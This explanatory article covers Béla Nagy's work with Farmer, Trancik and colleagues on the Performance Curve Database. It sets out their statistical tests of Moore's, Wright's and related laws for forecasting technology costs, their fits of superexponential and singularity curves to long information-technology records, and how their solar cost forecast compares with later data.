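# Béla Nagy on statistical laws for forecasting technological progress

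## Béla Nagy, the Performance Curve Database and the laws under test

Béla Nagy is a statistician who studied whether simple formulas can predict how fast a technology will get cheaper. As a postdoctoral fellow at the Santa Fe Institute, a research center in New Mexico, Nagy helped build a collection of historical cost records called the Performance Curve Database and, with colleagues, used it to compare the formulas.

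The best known of these formulas, Moore's law, began when Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a computer chip was doubling about every two years. Forecasters later generalized it to the hypothesis that a technology's unit cost falls by a constant percentage each year, which is the version Nagy tested. Its main rival, Wright's law, dates from 1936, when the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright studied the cost of building aircraft and tied it to the number already built. As economists now use the term, Wright's law holds that unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. Its graph is called an experience curve.

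The public record on Nagy is short and covers only his professional life. Trancik Lab, the MIT research group of his co-author Jessika Trancik, lists his bachelor's degrees in mathematics and computer science and a doctorate in statistics from the University of British Columbia. UBC Statistics' alumni entry, *Bela Nagy*, dates the doctorate to 2008 and gives the thesis topic as valid estimation and prediction in the analysis of a computer model. He then moved to Santa Fe.

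Nagy wrote his two main papers on technology with J. Doyne Farmer of the Santa Fe Institute and Trancik, who worked both there and at MIT. John Paul Gonzales, also at Santa Fe, co-wrote *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011), which examined whether information technology improves faster than exponentially. Quan Bui, of the institute and St. John's College in Santa Fe, co-wrote *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), the larger comparison of forecasting laws. According to a note in the 2013 paper, Trancik and Farmer developed the concept, and they designed the experiments and wrote the text with Nagy. Nagy performed the experiments and Bui analyzed the data. The US National Science Foundation funded the work, with part of the money coming from Boeing. The authors state that neither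 funder had a role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

### Six hypotheses about falling costs

Moore's law describes exponential change. A product that costs $100 and gets 10% cheaper every year costs $90 after one year, $81 after two and about $73 after three. Its cost halves roughly every six and a half years, regardless of how much factories produce.

Wright's law is a power law in which cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to a fixed negative power. Suppose cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. If the thousandth unit costs $100, the two-thousandth costs $80, the four-thousandth $64 and the eight-thousandth about $51. Each step takes twice as many new units as the one before, so at a factory that makes a steady thousand units a year, cost falls more and more slowly. The product still costs about $41 in year 16, whereas one that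 started at $100 in year 1 and got 10% cheaper each year would cost about $21.

The 20% figure is realistic for at least one product, solar panels. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* says their price typically falls by that much with each doubling of installed capacity, based on an average across published studies. The article's own prices, $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, imply a fall closer to 24% per doubling over about 21 doublings.

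Such a record is generally called a performance curve. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, Farmer, Redner and Trancik (2009) define it as a plot of any performance measure against any measure of experience, and trace the first studies to the 19th century. The Santa Fe group also plotted cost against calendar time, because Moore's law describes change over time.

For the 2013 comparison, Nagy and colleagues took six hypotheses from the earlier literature and wrote each as an equation for the logarithm of cost. Equal percentage changes are equal steps on a logarithmic scale, so a constant rate of improvement becomes a straight line that ordinary regression can fit. In the table, *y* is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, *t* is the year, *q* is the number of units made in that year and *x* is cumulative production up to and including that year. The constants *a*,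 *b* and *c* come from fitting the equation to a technology's past data. The table omits the random noise term in each equation.

| Hypothesis | What cost depends on | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | Time | log *y* = *a*·*t* + *b* |
| Wright | Cumulative production | log *y* = *a*·log *x* + *b* |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the previous year | log *y* = *a*·log(*x* − *q*) + *b* |
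| Goddard | Annual production | log *y* = *a*·log *q* + *b* |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual production and earlier cumulative production | log *y* = *a*·log *q* + *c*·log(*x* − *q*) + *b* |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | log *y* = *a*·*t* + *c*·log *x* + *b* |

Without the logarithms, Moore's law is *y* = *B*·e^(−*mt*), Wright's is *y* = *B*·*x*^(−*w*) and Goddard's is *y* = *B*·*q*^(−*s*), with all constants positive. In Wright's law, a 20% fall in *y* per doubling of *x* corresponds to a *w* of about 0.32.

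Each equation reflects a different explanation of progress. Economists usually read Wright's law as learning by doing, with cumulative production standing in for the effort people have put into a product, and what they learn never being lost. Goddard, writing in 1982 to debunk the learning curve, credited economies of scale instead. If an industry shrinks and annual production falls, Goddard's equation predicts that costs will rise again, while Wright's law predicts that the gains will remain because cumulative production never falls. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, who studied a large maker of specialty chemicals, include both learning and scale. Nordhaus combines learning with a trend that depends only on time.

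The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law matters for policy. If Moore's law is right, progress follows a schedule that neither research spending nor subsidies can change, whereas under Wright's law a government can make solar panels cheaper sooner by buying more of them. Nagy and colleagues illustrate this with solar production, which at the time was doubling about every three years. If that growth suddenly sped up, Wright's law would predict that costs would fall faster, while Moore's law would predict that they would keep falling at the same rate. The policy conclusion assumes that increased production causes costs to fall. A good fit alone cannot establish this, because people also buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Wright's law is also harder to use because it gives the cost at a certain level of production, so anyone who wants the cost in a certain year has to forecast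 production first.

Small differences in the fitted numbers can also change investment estimates by billions of dollars. *Patterns of technological evolution* (Farmer 2009), a set of slides for a Santa Fe summer school, reproduces estimates of the investment a technology would need before it could break even with an established competitor such as coal. The estimates depend on the progress ratio, the fraction of the cost that remains after each doubling of production. The required investment is $30 billion at a ratio of 0.75, $60 billion at 0.80 and $300 billion at 0.85. The same slides show two published curves for solar panels, with ratios of 0.74 and 0.83. Because published ratios differ this much even for a well-studied product, a forecaster could arrive at almost any estimate within that range. Farmer also listed a lack of out-of-sample testing, which checks a curve against data not used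 to fit it, as one of the field's problems.

### The Performance Curve Database

Such tests need long records of cost and production for many products. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) credit the original development of the Performance Curve Database to "Bela Nagy and collaborators". The Santa Fe Institute published it on the web, and the 2013 paper describes it as the largest of its kind. The team took the figures from research articles, government reports, market research and other published sources, and its selection depended mostly on what data it could find.

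A technology had to meet two conditions to enter the 2013 study. Its functional unit, such as a kilowatt-hour or a ton of a chemical, had to stay the same throughout the record. The record also had to contain both production and cost (or price) for at least ten years, with no year missing. Sixty-two data sets met both conditions, each covering between 10 and 39 years. Nagy and colleagues grouped them as chemical, hardware, energy and other.

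Farmer and Lafond later published a list of 66 technologies, drawn mostly from the database, which shows roughly what it contains. Of these, 43 are chemicals or metals, such as polystyrene, ammonia and aluminum, and ten are energy technologies. Only four are computer or electronic hardware (transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes). The rest include milk, beer, kitchen ranges, black-and-white televisions and DNA sequencing. Their rates of improvement differ widely. The cost of transistors fell by about 39% a year and that of milk by about 2%, while the cost of nuclear electricity rose. A finding that holds across the whole collection is therefore mainly about industrial chemicals. Much of the chemical data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so many of these chemicals are tracked in the middle of the 20th century.

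The collection probably also overrepresents successful technologies. A product that failed after three years cannot supply ten years of data, and statisticians seldom keep long price series for products that sell poorly. Our World in Data says that most technologies do not follow Wright's law at all, and gives bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples. Even if ten of the 62 technologies fit a law perfectly, that would not show how often newly invented products will follow it.

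Nagy and colleagues acknowledged that the data almost certainly contain significant errors, which they could not quantify directly. Some series record prices and others costs, and prices also change with profit margins. Units that look constant may also change over time. A transistor inside a modern chip is very different from the separate component of the 1960s, and Farmer and Lafond point out that the quality of television sets rose dramatically while the unit in the data remained one set.

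The 2013 paper pools many independent data sets so that errors in different directions tend to cancel. This works for random errors, but less well for errors that all point the same way, such as unrecorded improvements in quality, which make progress look slower than it was. Still, Farmer and Lafond dropped duplicate series for the same technology, tried removing various other parts of the data, and found that their basic results did not depend on what they left in. They expect that cleaner data would improve forecasts.

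The database has also been used and discussed outside Santa Fe. Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023) charts the Farmer and Lafond list from 1929 to 2013 and offers the figures for download. The *technological forecasting* entry on the forum LessWrong calls Nagy's database "perhaps the most systematic attempt at such extrapolation". It also warns that an exponential curve looks just like the early part of an S-shaped curve that later levels off, so ten or twenty years of data are often not enough to distinguish them.

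### The 2009 talk and the Oxford seminar

Nagy presented the research in New York on October 4, 2009, at the Singularity Summit. This was an annual conference on artificial intelligence and accelerating technological change, organized by the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) lists Nagy among the speakers as a postdoctoral fellow. His talk, "More than Moore: Comparing Forecasts of Technological Progress", was scheduled for 8:00 to 8:20 a.m., after a talk by the inventor Ray Kurzweil on the "ubiquity and predictability" of exponential growth in information technology. In his abstract, Nagy made the more modest point that data on production may improve on forecasts based on time alone.

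Accounts of the talk are scarce. The blogger Razib Khan reviewed the conference session by session in *Singularity Summit 2009*, but says he slept through this one after a late night. The New Atlantis (2009) had a live-blogger in New York, who skipped the first short talks of the day as peripheral to the subject. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page links to an audio recording, without a transcript.

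Farmer's slides, from June of that year, give the best written account of where the research stood. The team was then working with 17 data sets. For each one, they took every possible starting year, fitted the equations to the data before it, and compared the resulting forecasts with what happened later, which is called hindcasting. They measured each error as the logarithm of the ratio of actual to predicted cost, and used the square root of its absolute value as the score, so lower was better. The equation of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen had the best starting score, 0.188, followed by Wright's law with 0.202, Goddard's with 0.230 and Moore's with 0.241. Scores for all the laws worsened by about 0.025 with each additional year of forecast horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it is about.

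According to Farmer, Sinclair's equation consistently beat Moore's and Goddard's, but its lead over Wright's was not statistically significant. This fits the abstract of Nagy's talk, since the leading equations all used cumulative production. With only 17 data sets, however, a single technology could affect the ranking. Leaving out the transistor series improved Moore's score to 0.219 and worsened Goddard's to 0.234, which changed which of the two came last. In the 2013 study of 62 technologies, Wright's law narrowly replaced Sinclair's equation in first place. The slides conclude that the improvement of existing technologies is predictable, but leave open how to deal with new ones.

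Nagy later described the work at a seminar in Oxford, by which time the emphasis had moved from finding the best-performing law to explaining why the laws performed so similarly. In the undated abstract, Nagy reported that all the technologies studied so far fit a single framework, "Sahal's Law", that could reconcile Moore's law with Wright's. The name refers to Devendra Sahal's 1979 observation that the two laws give the same cost path if cumulative production grows exponentially. Farmer's slides had already included the formula.

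This explains how forecasters could argue for decades over two laws that both seemed to work. It does not settle the policy question of whether making more of something would have made it cheaper sooner. Researchers cannot tell from past costs if production grew at a steady rate. They need industries in which production surged or stalled, and Nagy and colleagues conceded in 2013 that their database did not contain enough of them.

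## Curve fits to long records: is progress in information technology exponential?

Most cost records are too short to show whether the yearly rate of improvement in Moore's law stays constant, but some measures of information technology go back more than a century. Nagy and colleagues examined six of them in a 2011 paper in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. They found superexponential growth, meaning that the rate of improvement had risen, so performance took less and less time to double.

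### Six long records

The data came from a collection that Koh and Magee published in 2006. It covers storing, transmitting and computing with information. Each function has one measure of raw performance and one of performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation. Storage, for instance, is measured by how much information fits in a given volume and by how much a dollar buys. Five of the six series start in the nineteenth century.

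Each series follows a function through several generations of equipment. The computing record begins with mechanical calculators and continues through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, while the storage record runs from punch cards to magnetic tape and then to magnetic and optical disks. Nagy and colleagues kept only the points that beat every earlier one, so each series is a sequence of world records. They did this because Koh and Magee's data have many gaps, and this method required knowing only the best machine of its time. A period of stagnation therefore leaves a gap in the series instead of a run of flat points. The six series come in pairs that describe the same function, and often the same machines, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence.

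Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each measure, which assumes exponential growth. Ordinary linear regression also assumes that the deviations from the line are independent. Nagy and colleagues checked the deviations and found that neither assumption held. The trends bent upward, and a record above the line tended to have neighbors above it too. Treating such neighbors as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The team therefore modeled the correlation between two deviations as fading exponentially with the years between them, and replaced the straight line with a curve that could bend either way.

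### The fitted curve

The curve gives performance *y* in year *t* as

*y*(*t*) = (1 + *λ*(*α* + *βt*))^(1/*λ*)

The constants *α* and *β* set the starting level and the initial speed, and *λ* sets the shape. As *λ* approaches 0, the formula approaches the exponential e^(*α* + *βt*). Growth is slower than exponential when *λ* is positive and faster when it is negative. A statistician can therefore test whether progress is exponential by testing whether *λ* differs from zero.

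With *λ* = −0.1, *α* = 0 and *β* = 0.1, the formula becomes (1 − 0.01*t*)^(−10), which starts at 1 in year 0 with a doubling time of 6.9 years. The doubling time then shrinks by about 25 days every year. By year 50 it is 3.5 years and performance has reached 1,024. By year 90 it is about eight months and performance is 10 billion. In year 100 the expression in brackets and the doubling time both reach zero, and performance becomes infinite.

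In all six series, *λ* was negative and statistically significant. This does not necessarily conflict with using Moore's law on shorter records, such as those of the 62 technologies in the later study. In the example above, the doubling time falls only from 6.9 to 5.5 years over the first two decades, which a forecaster with noisy data could easily mistake for a constant rate.

### What a finite-time singularity means

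A curve that reaches infinity at a definite date has a finite-time singularity. If *β* is positive, any negative *λ* produces one in the year −(*α* + 1/*λ*)/*β*. Nagy and colleagues calculated this year for each of the six series but considered the results useless for timing because the standard errors were so large. They also distinguished this mathematical singularity, a division by zero, from the "technological singularity" of writers such as Kurzweil, a time when technological change transforms human life so deeply that nobody can predict what follows.

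In a shorter piece from the same spring, *The singularity as a phase transition*, three of the four authors (Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales, 2011) argued that people dismiss finite-time singularities because they take the infinity literally. They read the singularity's date as the latest point at which the old trend can still hold, so some other pattern must replace it by then. They noted that this agrees with one common view of the technological singularity, as a point beyond which prediction fails.

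Their main example was human population. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a similar curve to the number of people on Earth and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The trend broke long before that date, mostly because people were having fewer children. According to the Slate Star Codex essay *1960*, the world economy's doubling time also shrank for most of history and stopped shrinking around 1960. In both cases the curve described the past well, but its singularity date was a poor guide to when the trend would break.

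This is a general difficulty with such curves. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) points out that growth in real systems can be expected to slow as resources run short, and that fits over long periods can leave very wide bounds on the singularity date. Nagy and colleagues mentioned that growth in information technology could be slowed by fundamental physical limits on computation and, perhaps sooner, by the cost of building a chip factory, which one investor estimated was doubling every three years.

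### Three ways to accelerate

A singularity follows from the chosen formula, and other formulas can accelerate without one. Nagy and colleagues tried two that were already in circulation.

One model consists of two exponentials joined end to end, with a sudden change in growth rate where they meet. The economist William Nordhaus described the history of computing this way in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which collected data on 253 devices. He found that performance rose by only around 3% a year until the 1940s, roughly in line with the rest of the economy. The best-fitting date for the break was 1944, although neighboring years fit almost as well. Progress after that was fast but uneven. His estimates imply that the cost of computing halved every 1.5 years in the decade after 1945, every 3.2 years in the decade after 1975 and every 0.9 years in the decade after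 1985. A smooth curve does not capture these swings, whether or not it has a singularity.

An analyst who fits joined exponentials can put the joints almost anywhere. *What Next?*, a paper on research goals for computing, divides much the same history into three periods, with performance per dollar doubling every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after that. To reduce this freedom, Nagy and colleagues allowed only one break and estimated its date from the data. They did not treat the resulting dates as technological revolutions. They also expected the formula to forecast badly, because if the pace can change once, there is no reason to rule out another change.

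The other rival is Kurzweil's double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The doubling time shrinks by a constant percentage each year, so it never reaches zero and there is no singularity. The version in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* implies that the calculations per second that $1,000 buys were doubling every 4.1 years in 1900 and every 1.2 years in 2000. Nagy and colleagues noticed that Kurzweil had also derived curves with singularities, but had rejected them because infinite knowledge seemed impossible in a finite world.

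The table shows why it is hard to choose between these curves. The constants are illustrative, not fitted to data. Every curve starts at 1 with a doubling time of 6.9 years. That doubling time stays constant for the plain exponential and falls to 3.5 years by year 50 for the others. The joined exponentials switch to the shorter doubling time in year 25.

| Year | Plain exponential | Joined exponentials | Double exponential | Curve with a singularity |
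|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 148 | 1,808 | 1,358 | 1,024 |
| 90 | 8,103 | 5.4 million | 60 million | 10 billion |
| 100 | 22,026 | 40 million | 2.5 billion | infinite |

In year 50 the three accelerating curves are within a factor of two of each other, a small difference on a scale that covers several powers of ten. Forty years later the highest is almost 2,000 times the lowest. The curves that Nagy and colleagues fitted were also close together over the period with data, then diverged sharply.

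The team compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls when a curve fits the data more closely and rises with every extra constant the curve needs. Lower scores are better. The penalty matters because a formula with more constants can nearly always get closer to the data, whether or not it describes them better. The plain exponential had four constants, including two for the noise, the joined exponentials had six, and the other two curves had five.

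The joined exponentials scored better than the curve with a singularity on all of the six measures except transmission speed. The double exponential scored worse than the curve with a singularity on four of the six. Nagy and colleagues considered these differences much too small to rank the curves.

They could still reject the plain exponential, because it is a special case of two of its rivals. It is the first curve with *λ* set to zero, and the joined pair with no change of pace. The team could therefore test whether the extra constants were needed, and they were in both comparisons, for all six measures. (The p-values for the joined pair are best read as approximate, since the date of a break has no meaning if there was no break.) None of the three accelerating curves is a special case of another, and they fit the existing data about equally well.

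This makes *The singularity as a phase transition* look somewhat one-sided. It called singularity scenarios "possible, plausible" and deserving of serious attention, partly on the grounds that its curve usually fit better than Kurzweil's. It did not mention the joined exponentials, which usually fit better still and have no singularity. The journal paper includes all of the curves and leaves the choice among them open, and the evidence supports no stronger conclusion.

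### Why progress might accelerate

Because the fits are so close, a convincing explanation of the acceleration could help to decide between them. The appendix to the 2011 paper offers one for the curve with a singularity. If a record-breaking machine needs many separate advances and can appear only when the last of them is ready, its date is the maximum of many random dates. Such maximums usually follow one of three "extreme value" distributions if the separate dates are sufficiently independent.

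The second step connects dates to costs. Nagy and colleagues assumed that the cost of a technology at a given date depends only on the probability that the innovation has happened by then, that cost falls as this probability rises, and that the costs of independent technologies add up. Only a logarithm meets these conditions, so cost is proportional to minus the logarithm of the probability. Taking performance as the inverse of cost gives exactly the formula they had fitted. The three distributions correspond to negative, zero and positive *λ*. When *λ* is negative, the innovation has a last possible date, and performance becomes infinite on that date.

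The derivation shows that the formula could arise from a simple random process, but the team did not check its assumptions against the histories of actual inventions. The assumption linking probability to cost is particularly hard to justify on its own. In the lecture slides *Toward an evolutionary theory of technological change*, Farmer (2015) describes a more familiar mechanism for population and the economy, in which better technology supports more people, who produce more inventions. This feedback could also apply to computers, since engineers use them to design better ones, but the 2011 fits do not test this.

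### Data after 2005

Koh and Magee's records stop at about the time processor clock speeds stalled. Engineers had been able to shrink transistors and run them faster without the chip using more power, but this stopped being true around 2004.

*Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a post for MIRI by Rieber and a co-author, extended Koh and Magee's computing data with newer machines. They found that instructions per second per dollar were still rising exponentially, and mentioned no further acceleration. But the main type of computer memory was improving less per dollar than before. Hard drive prices fell steadily for about 30 years, rose when floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011, and then stayed fairly flat. The post relied on charts instead of formal tests, and a few years of slower progress could be a temporary interruption.

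A longer and more careful series points to a lasting slowdown in computing. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) matched processor prices to standard performance tests from 2000 to 2022. For running many integer calculations in parallel, a common type of work, their rates imply that cost halved every 1.2 years up to 2005, every 2.8 years in the following decade and every 5.9 years after 2015. Graphics processors, which took over much of the computation in machine learning, improved faster but also slowed. Their cost per calculation halved about every 2.1 years before 2015 and every 3.7 years afterwards.

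These figures do not directly continue the 2011 series, because Coyle and Hampton priced processors instead of whole computers and included tested machines in general, not only record-holders. Still, halving times grew nearly fivefold, whereas all three accelerating curves, if extended, would have them shrink. Kurzweil's version, for example, has performance per dollar doubling about once a year from 2015 on. The slowdown does not make the plain exponential a better description of the whole century, because a constant rate fits a trend that speeds up and then slows down no better than one that only speeds up.

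Nagy and colleagues warned that their curves merely summarized past performance and might not predict the future, even with the penalty for extra constants. They called such fits unreliable and said they were already running a larger study to test forecasts on data held back from the fitting.

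## Hindcasts: which law best predicts the cost of 62 technologies?

Nagy and colleagues published the larger study in *PLOS ONE* in 2013 and called it the first statistically rigorous comparison of the rival laws. They tested each law only on costs they had not used to fit it, unlike in the 2011 curve fits.

### Forecasting from every past date

The team applied their 2009 hindcasting method to 62 records. They refitted each law at every past date and scored its predictions for all later years by logarithmic error, so predicting half the actual cost counts as much as predicting double.

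The hindcasts produced 37,745 errors for the five laws that remained in the final comparison, or about 7,500 per law. These contain much less information than the same number of independent errors would. For example, forecasts made in 1960 and 1961 rest on almost the same data, and one unusual price in 1970 affects the scores of both. Long records also count for more, since a 39-year record allows at least fifteen to twenty times as many forecasts as a 10-year one. The evidence at the longest horizons comes from only a few products, such as aluminum, magnesium, memory chips and transistors.

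The forecasts start from the fitted trend line, not from the latest observed cost. If a product is 20% more expensive than its trend at the forecast date, the law predicts an immediate drop back to the line. The team kept the laws as earlier researchers had proposed them, and found that this also gave more stable errors than starting from the latest cost. But it means a forecast can be noticeably wrong even one year ahead.

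The procedure also favored the laws that use production. To score a 1960 forecast for 1970, the team gave Wright's law the actual production up to 1970. A forecaster in 1960 would have had to guess that number, and a wrong guess would have added to the error.

### A model of the errors

Simple averages would not give a fair ranking, because errors grow with the forecast horizon and neighboring forecasts tend to miss in the same direction. Nagy and colleagues therefore built a statistical model of the errors themselves. After trying many alternatives, they found that the square root of the absolute error rises in roughly a straight line with the horizon *h*, in years:

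√|error| = (*α* + *a*) + (*β* + *b*)·*h* + noise

Each law has its own intercept *α* and slope *β*. The intercept reflects the law's error at very short horizons, and the slope reflects how quickly that error grows as the horizon lengthens. The terms *a* and *b* adjust the intercept and slope for each technology, since some technologies are harder to predict than others.

The team treated each technology's *a* and *b* as a random draw from a two-dimensional bell curve, which takes three constants to describe. Estimating the pairs separately for all 62 technologies would have required 124. Another three constants describe the size of the noise and how quickly the correlation between two errors fades as their dates move apart. With an intercept and a slope for each of the five laws, the whole model has 16 constants, compared with 620 for fitting a separate line to every combination of law and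 technology.

The model gives each technology the same *a* and *b* under every law. It can therefore account for transistors being harder to predict than beer, but not for Wright's law predicting transistors better while Moore's law predicts beer better. If the best law does vary by technology, the model's tests probably overstate how certain the differences between laws are.

This comparison excludes Nordhaus's law, which combines time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but produced large and erratic errors on later data, which is typical of overfitting. Suppose, for example, that cumulative production has grown steadily at a rate of 0.20 a year and cost has fallen at a rate of 0.10. Nordhaus's equation can attribute the whole fall to time, attribute it all to production, or combine an upward trend of 0.30 a year with an extremely strong learning effect that outweighs it.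 All three versions fit the past perfectly, and with noisy data, chance may largely determine which one the regression produces. If production growth then slows to 0.10, the time version predicts that cost will keep falling at 0.10 a year, the production version predicts a fall of 0.05, and the extreme version predicts that cost will rise.

### Wright's law wins narrowly

Wright's law made the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as good. All five intercepts were between 0.16 and 0.19, and all five slopes between 0.024 and 0.028 a year. Goddard's law had a significantly higher intercept than any of the others, so it did worse at short horizons. The law of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen had a significantly steeper slope than Goddard's and both versions of Wright's, so it did worse at long horizons. Nagy and colleagues attributed this to its extra constant, which makes overfitting easier.

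Moore's law also did somewhat worse than Wright's at long horizons. Its slope was on the border of being rejected in favor of Wright's at the 5% significance level. This is weak evidence that Wright's law is better, especially since the hindcasts used the actual production figures for Wright's law. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly ahead. Nagy and colleagues suspected that the gap would widen over longer periods, because their earlier work had found that information technology improves at an increasing rate over the decades.

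The paper's abstract puts the growth in error at "a typical rate of 2.5% per year". This means that each year adds about 0.025 to the square root of the logarithmic error, not that a ten-year forecast is off by 25%. Squaring that root and then undoing the logarithm gives the error as a ratio of costs. The table shows this conversion for an intercept of 0.17 and a slope of 0.025. It assumes base-10 logarithms, consistent with a chart caption that equates an error of 0.5 with a factor of about three.

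| Years ahead | Root error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.195 | factor of 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.295 | factor of 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.42 | factor of 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.67 | factor of 2.8 |
| 30 | 0.92 | factor of 7 |

If a law predicts that a product will cost $10 in twenty years, a typical error would mean an actual cost of about $28 or $3.60. Under the model, about half of all errors are larger. With natural logarithms, the error factors would be much smaller, about 1.2 at ten years and 1.6 at twenty.

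Forecast error depends far more on the technology than on the law. The lowest intercept and slope among the laws give a typical ten-year error of 1.4, and the highest give 1.7. The same calculation with the lowest and highest adjustments for individual technologies gives a range from about 1.05 to 3.5, although no single technology necessarily combines both extremes. In logarithmic terms, the differences between technologies are roughly ten times as large as those between laws. Knowing how predictable a technology has been therefore helps a forecaster more than choosing the best law.

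The most predictable products included beer, refined cane sugar, sodium and aluminum. Beer, at least, improves slowly, and almost any method can predict a cost that barely changes. The five laws did not include the simplest forecast, that cost will stay the same. For a product that gets 5% cheaper every year, that forecast would be off by a factor of about 1.7 after ten years, not much worse than the laws' typical error across all 62 technologies. For transistors, which got about 39% cheaper every year, it would be off by a factor of 140. The laws are therefore most useful for technologies that improve quickly, and the study doesn't show how much better they are than a no-change forecast for slow ones.

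### Why Moore's law and Wright's law nearly tie

The two laws have very different economic interpretations, so Nagy and colleagues found it surprising that they performed so similarly. They explained it with Sahal's observation, which takes only a few lines of algebra. Under Moore's law, cost falls exponentially at a rate *m*:

*y* = *B*·e^(−*mt*)

Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate *g*:

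*x* = *A*·e^(*gt*)

The second equation can be solved for time, giving *t* = ln(*x*/*A*)/*g*. Substituting this into the first gives

*y* = *B*·(*x*/*A*)^(−*m*/*g*)

This is Wright's law, with an exponent *w* = *m*/*g*. Conversely, if Wright's law is true and cumulative production grows exponentially, cost follows Moore's law at the rate *m* = *wg*.

With *m* = 0.10 and *g* = 0.20, *w* is 0.5. Cost falls by 9.5% a year, cumulative production doubles every three and a half years, and each doubling cuts cost by 29%. A product that starts at $100 costs $37 after ten years under either law. The table shows the predicted cost in year 20 if the growth rate of cumulative production changes in year 10 while both laws keep their constants.

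| Growth rate after year 10 | Moore's law | Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (unchanged) | $13.50 | $13.50 |
| 0.40 (doubled) | $13.50 | $5.00 |
| 0.10 (halved) | $13.50 | $22.30 |

If an industry's growth rate doubles, the laws' predictions eventually differ by a factor of 2.7. Ten-year forecasts are typically off by a factor of 1.5, and often by much more, so one such industry would not be enough to show which law predicts better. The database contained too few industries with sharp, lasting changes in growth rate to make that comparison. Later researchers looked for such changes in wartime production.

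Cumulative production rose roughly exponentially in almost every record, a regularity that Nagy and colleagues believed nobody had reported before. The fit ranged from very good to rather poor, partly because many series were short and noisy. The team also estimated *w* directly for each technology and found it close to *m*/*g* throughout the collection, which they took as confirmation of Sahal's observation. The two values would agree whichever law described the real cause.

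The same algebra weakens another of the study's conclusions. Nagy and colleagues reasoned that because Goddard's law did worse at short horizons, cumulative production must contain information that annual production lacks, which suggests learning. Because Goddard's law was not much worse overall, they concluded that economies of scale matter too. But if production grows exponentially, annual production is a fixed share of cumulative production, about 18% when *g* is 0.20, and Goddard's equation also gives the same cost path. Its weakness at short horizons could come from fluctuations in annual production, which a running total smooths out. The team acknowledged that annual production rarely fell much in their data, and that cases where it did would provide a better test.

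### The solar forecast and what happened

To show how the method could be used, Nagy and colleagues forecast the cost of electricity from residential solar systems by fitting Moore's law to data from 1977 to 2009. Their central forecast was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents for 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. These forecasts exclude the cost of storing electricity. The ranges show the expected size of the error in either direction, not confidence limits, so under the team's model about half of outcomes should fall outside them.

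The closest official figures come from Ramasamy, Zuboy and colleagues (2025). *Documenting 15 Years of Reductions in U.S. Solar Photovoltaic System Costs* divides a system's lifetime cost by the electricity it produces, and gives 15.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024 dollars for a residential system in 2020. This figure has to be adjusted for inflation before it can be compared with the forecast, which was probably in 2005 dollars. Our World in Data's *Cost of generating electricity (new capacity) using photovoltaic cells in the US* (2026) gives that unit for a series drawn partly from the 2013 study. US consumer prices rose by about 60% between 2005 and 2024, so 15.5 cents becomes about 9.7 cents. If the forecast was in 2009 dollars, the comparable figure is about 10.6 cents.

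Either way, the outcome was within the range and 1.6 to 1.8 times the central forecast. The error model implies a miss of about this size eleven years ahead. This is modest evidence for the method, because the range had only about an even chance of containing the outcome. The comparison is also approximate, since official estimates depend on assumptions about interest rates and how long a system lasts, and the older record may have used different assumptions.

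Ramasamy and colleagues give a 2020 cost of 5.5 cents for utility-scale solar plants. Comparing this directly with the 6 cents that the 2013 study predicted for homes would make the forecast look better than it was. In 2005 dollars, the utility-scale cost is about 3.4 cents. Nagy and colleagues noted that industrial-scale solar typically cost about two-thirds as much as residential, which would make their forecast for large plants 4 cents. On that basis, the forecast was slightly too pessimistic about large plants and too optimistic about homes.

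The central forecast for 2030 is now very unlikely to come true for homes. The forecast of two cents in 2005 dollars is about 3.2 cents in 2024 dollars, and the official residential cost in 2024 was still 14.6 cents. That cost would have to fall by 78% in six years, after falling by only 6% in the previous four. The breakdown by Ramasamy and colleagues shows why progress slowed. The panels in a residential system cost $3.28 per watt in the 2010 benchmark and $0.40 in 2024, when the whole system cost $3.25. Even free panels would therefore have made the system only 12% cheaper. About half the total went on soft costs other than installation labor, such as permits, overheads and finding customers.

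More recent figures do not change this much. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Solar Photovoltaic System Cost Benchmarks* put a residential system at $2.95 per watt in early 2025, lower than in 2024 but still above the $2.87 of 2023. In the most optimistic 2030 scenario in the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Residential PV* (2025), panels cost $0.10 per watt, inverters $0.17, and labor and other equipment 30% less than in 2024. With soft costs unchanged, those savings would lower the price of the 2024 system to about $2.50 per watt, a much smaller fall than required. The forecast's range for 2030 will probably still contain the outcome, since its upper end, about 17.7 cents in 2024 dollars, is more than homes already pay. But the outcome could easily land in that range because its top is more than 27 times its bottom.

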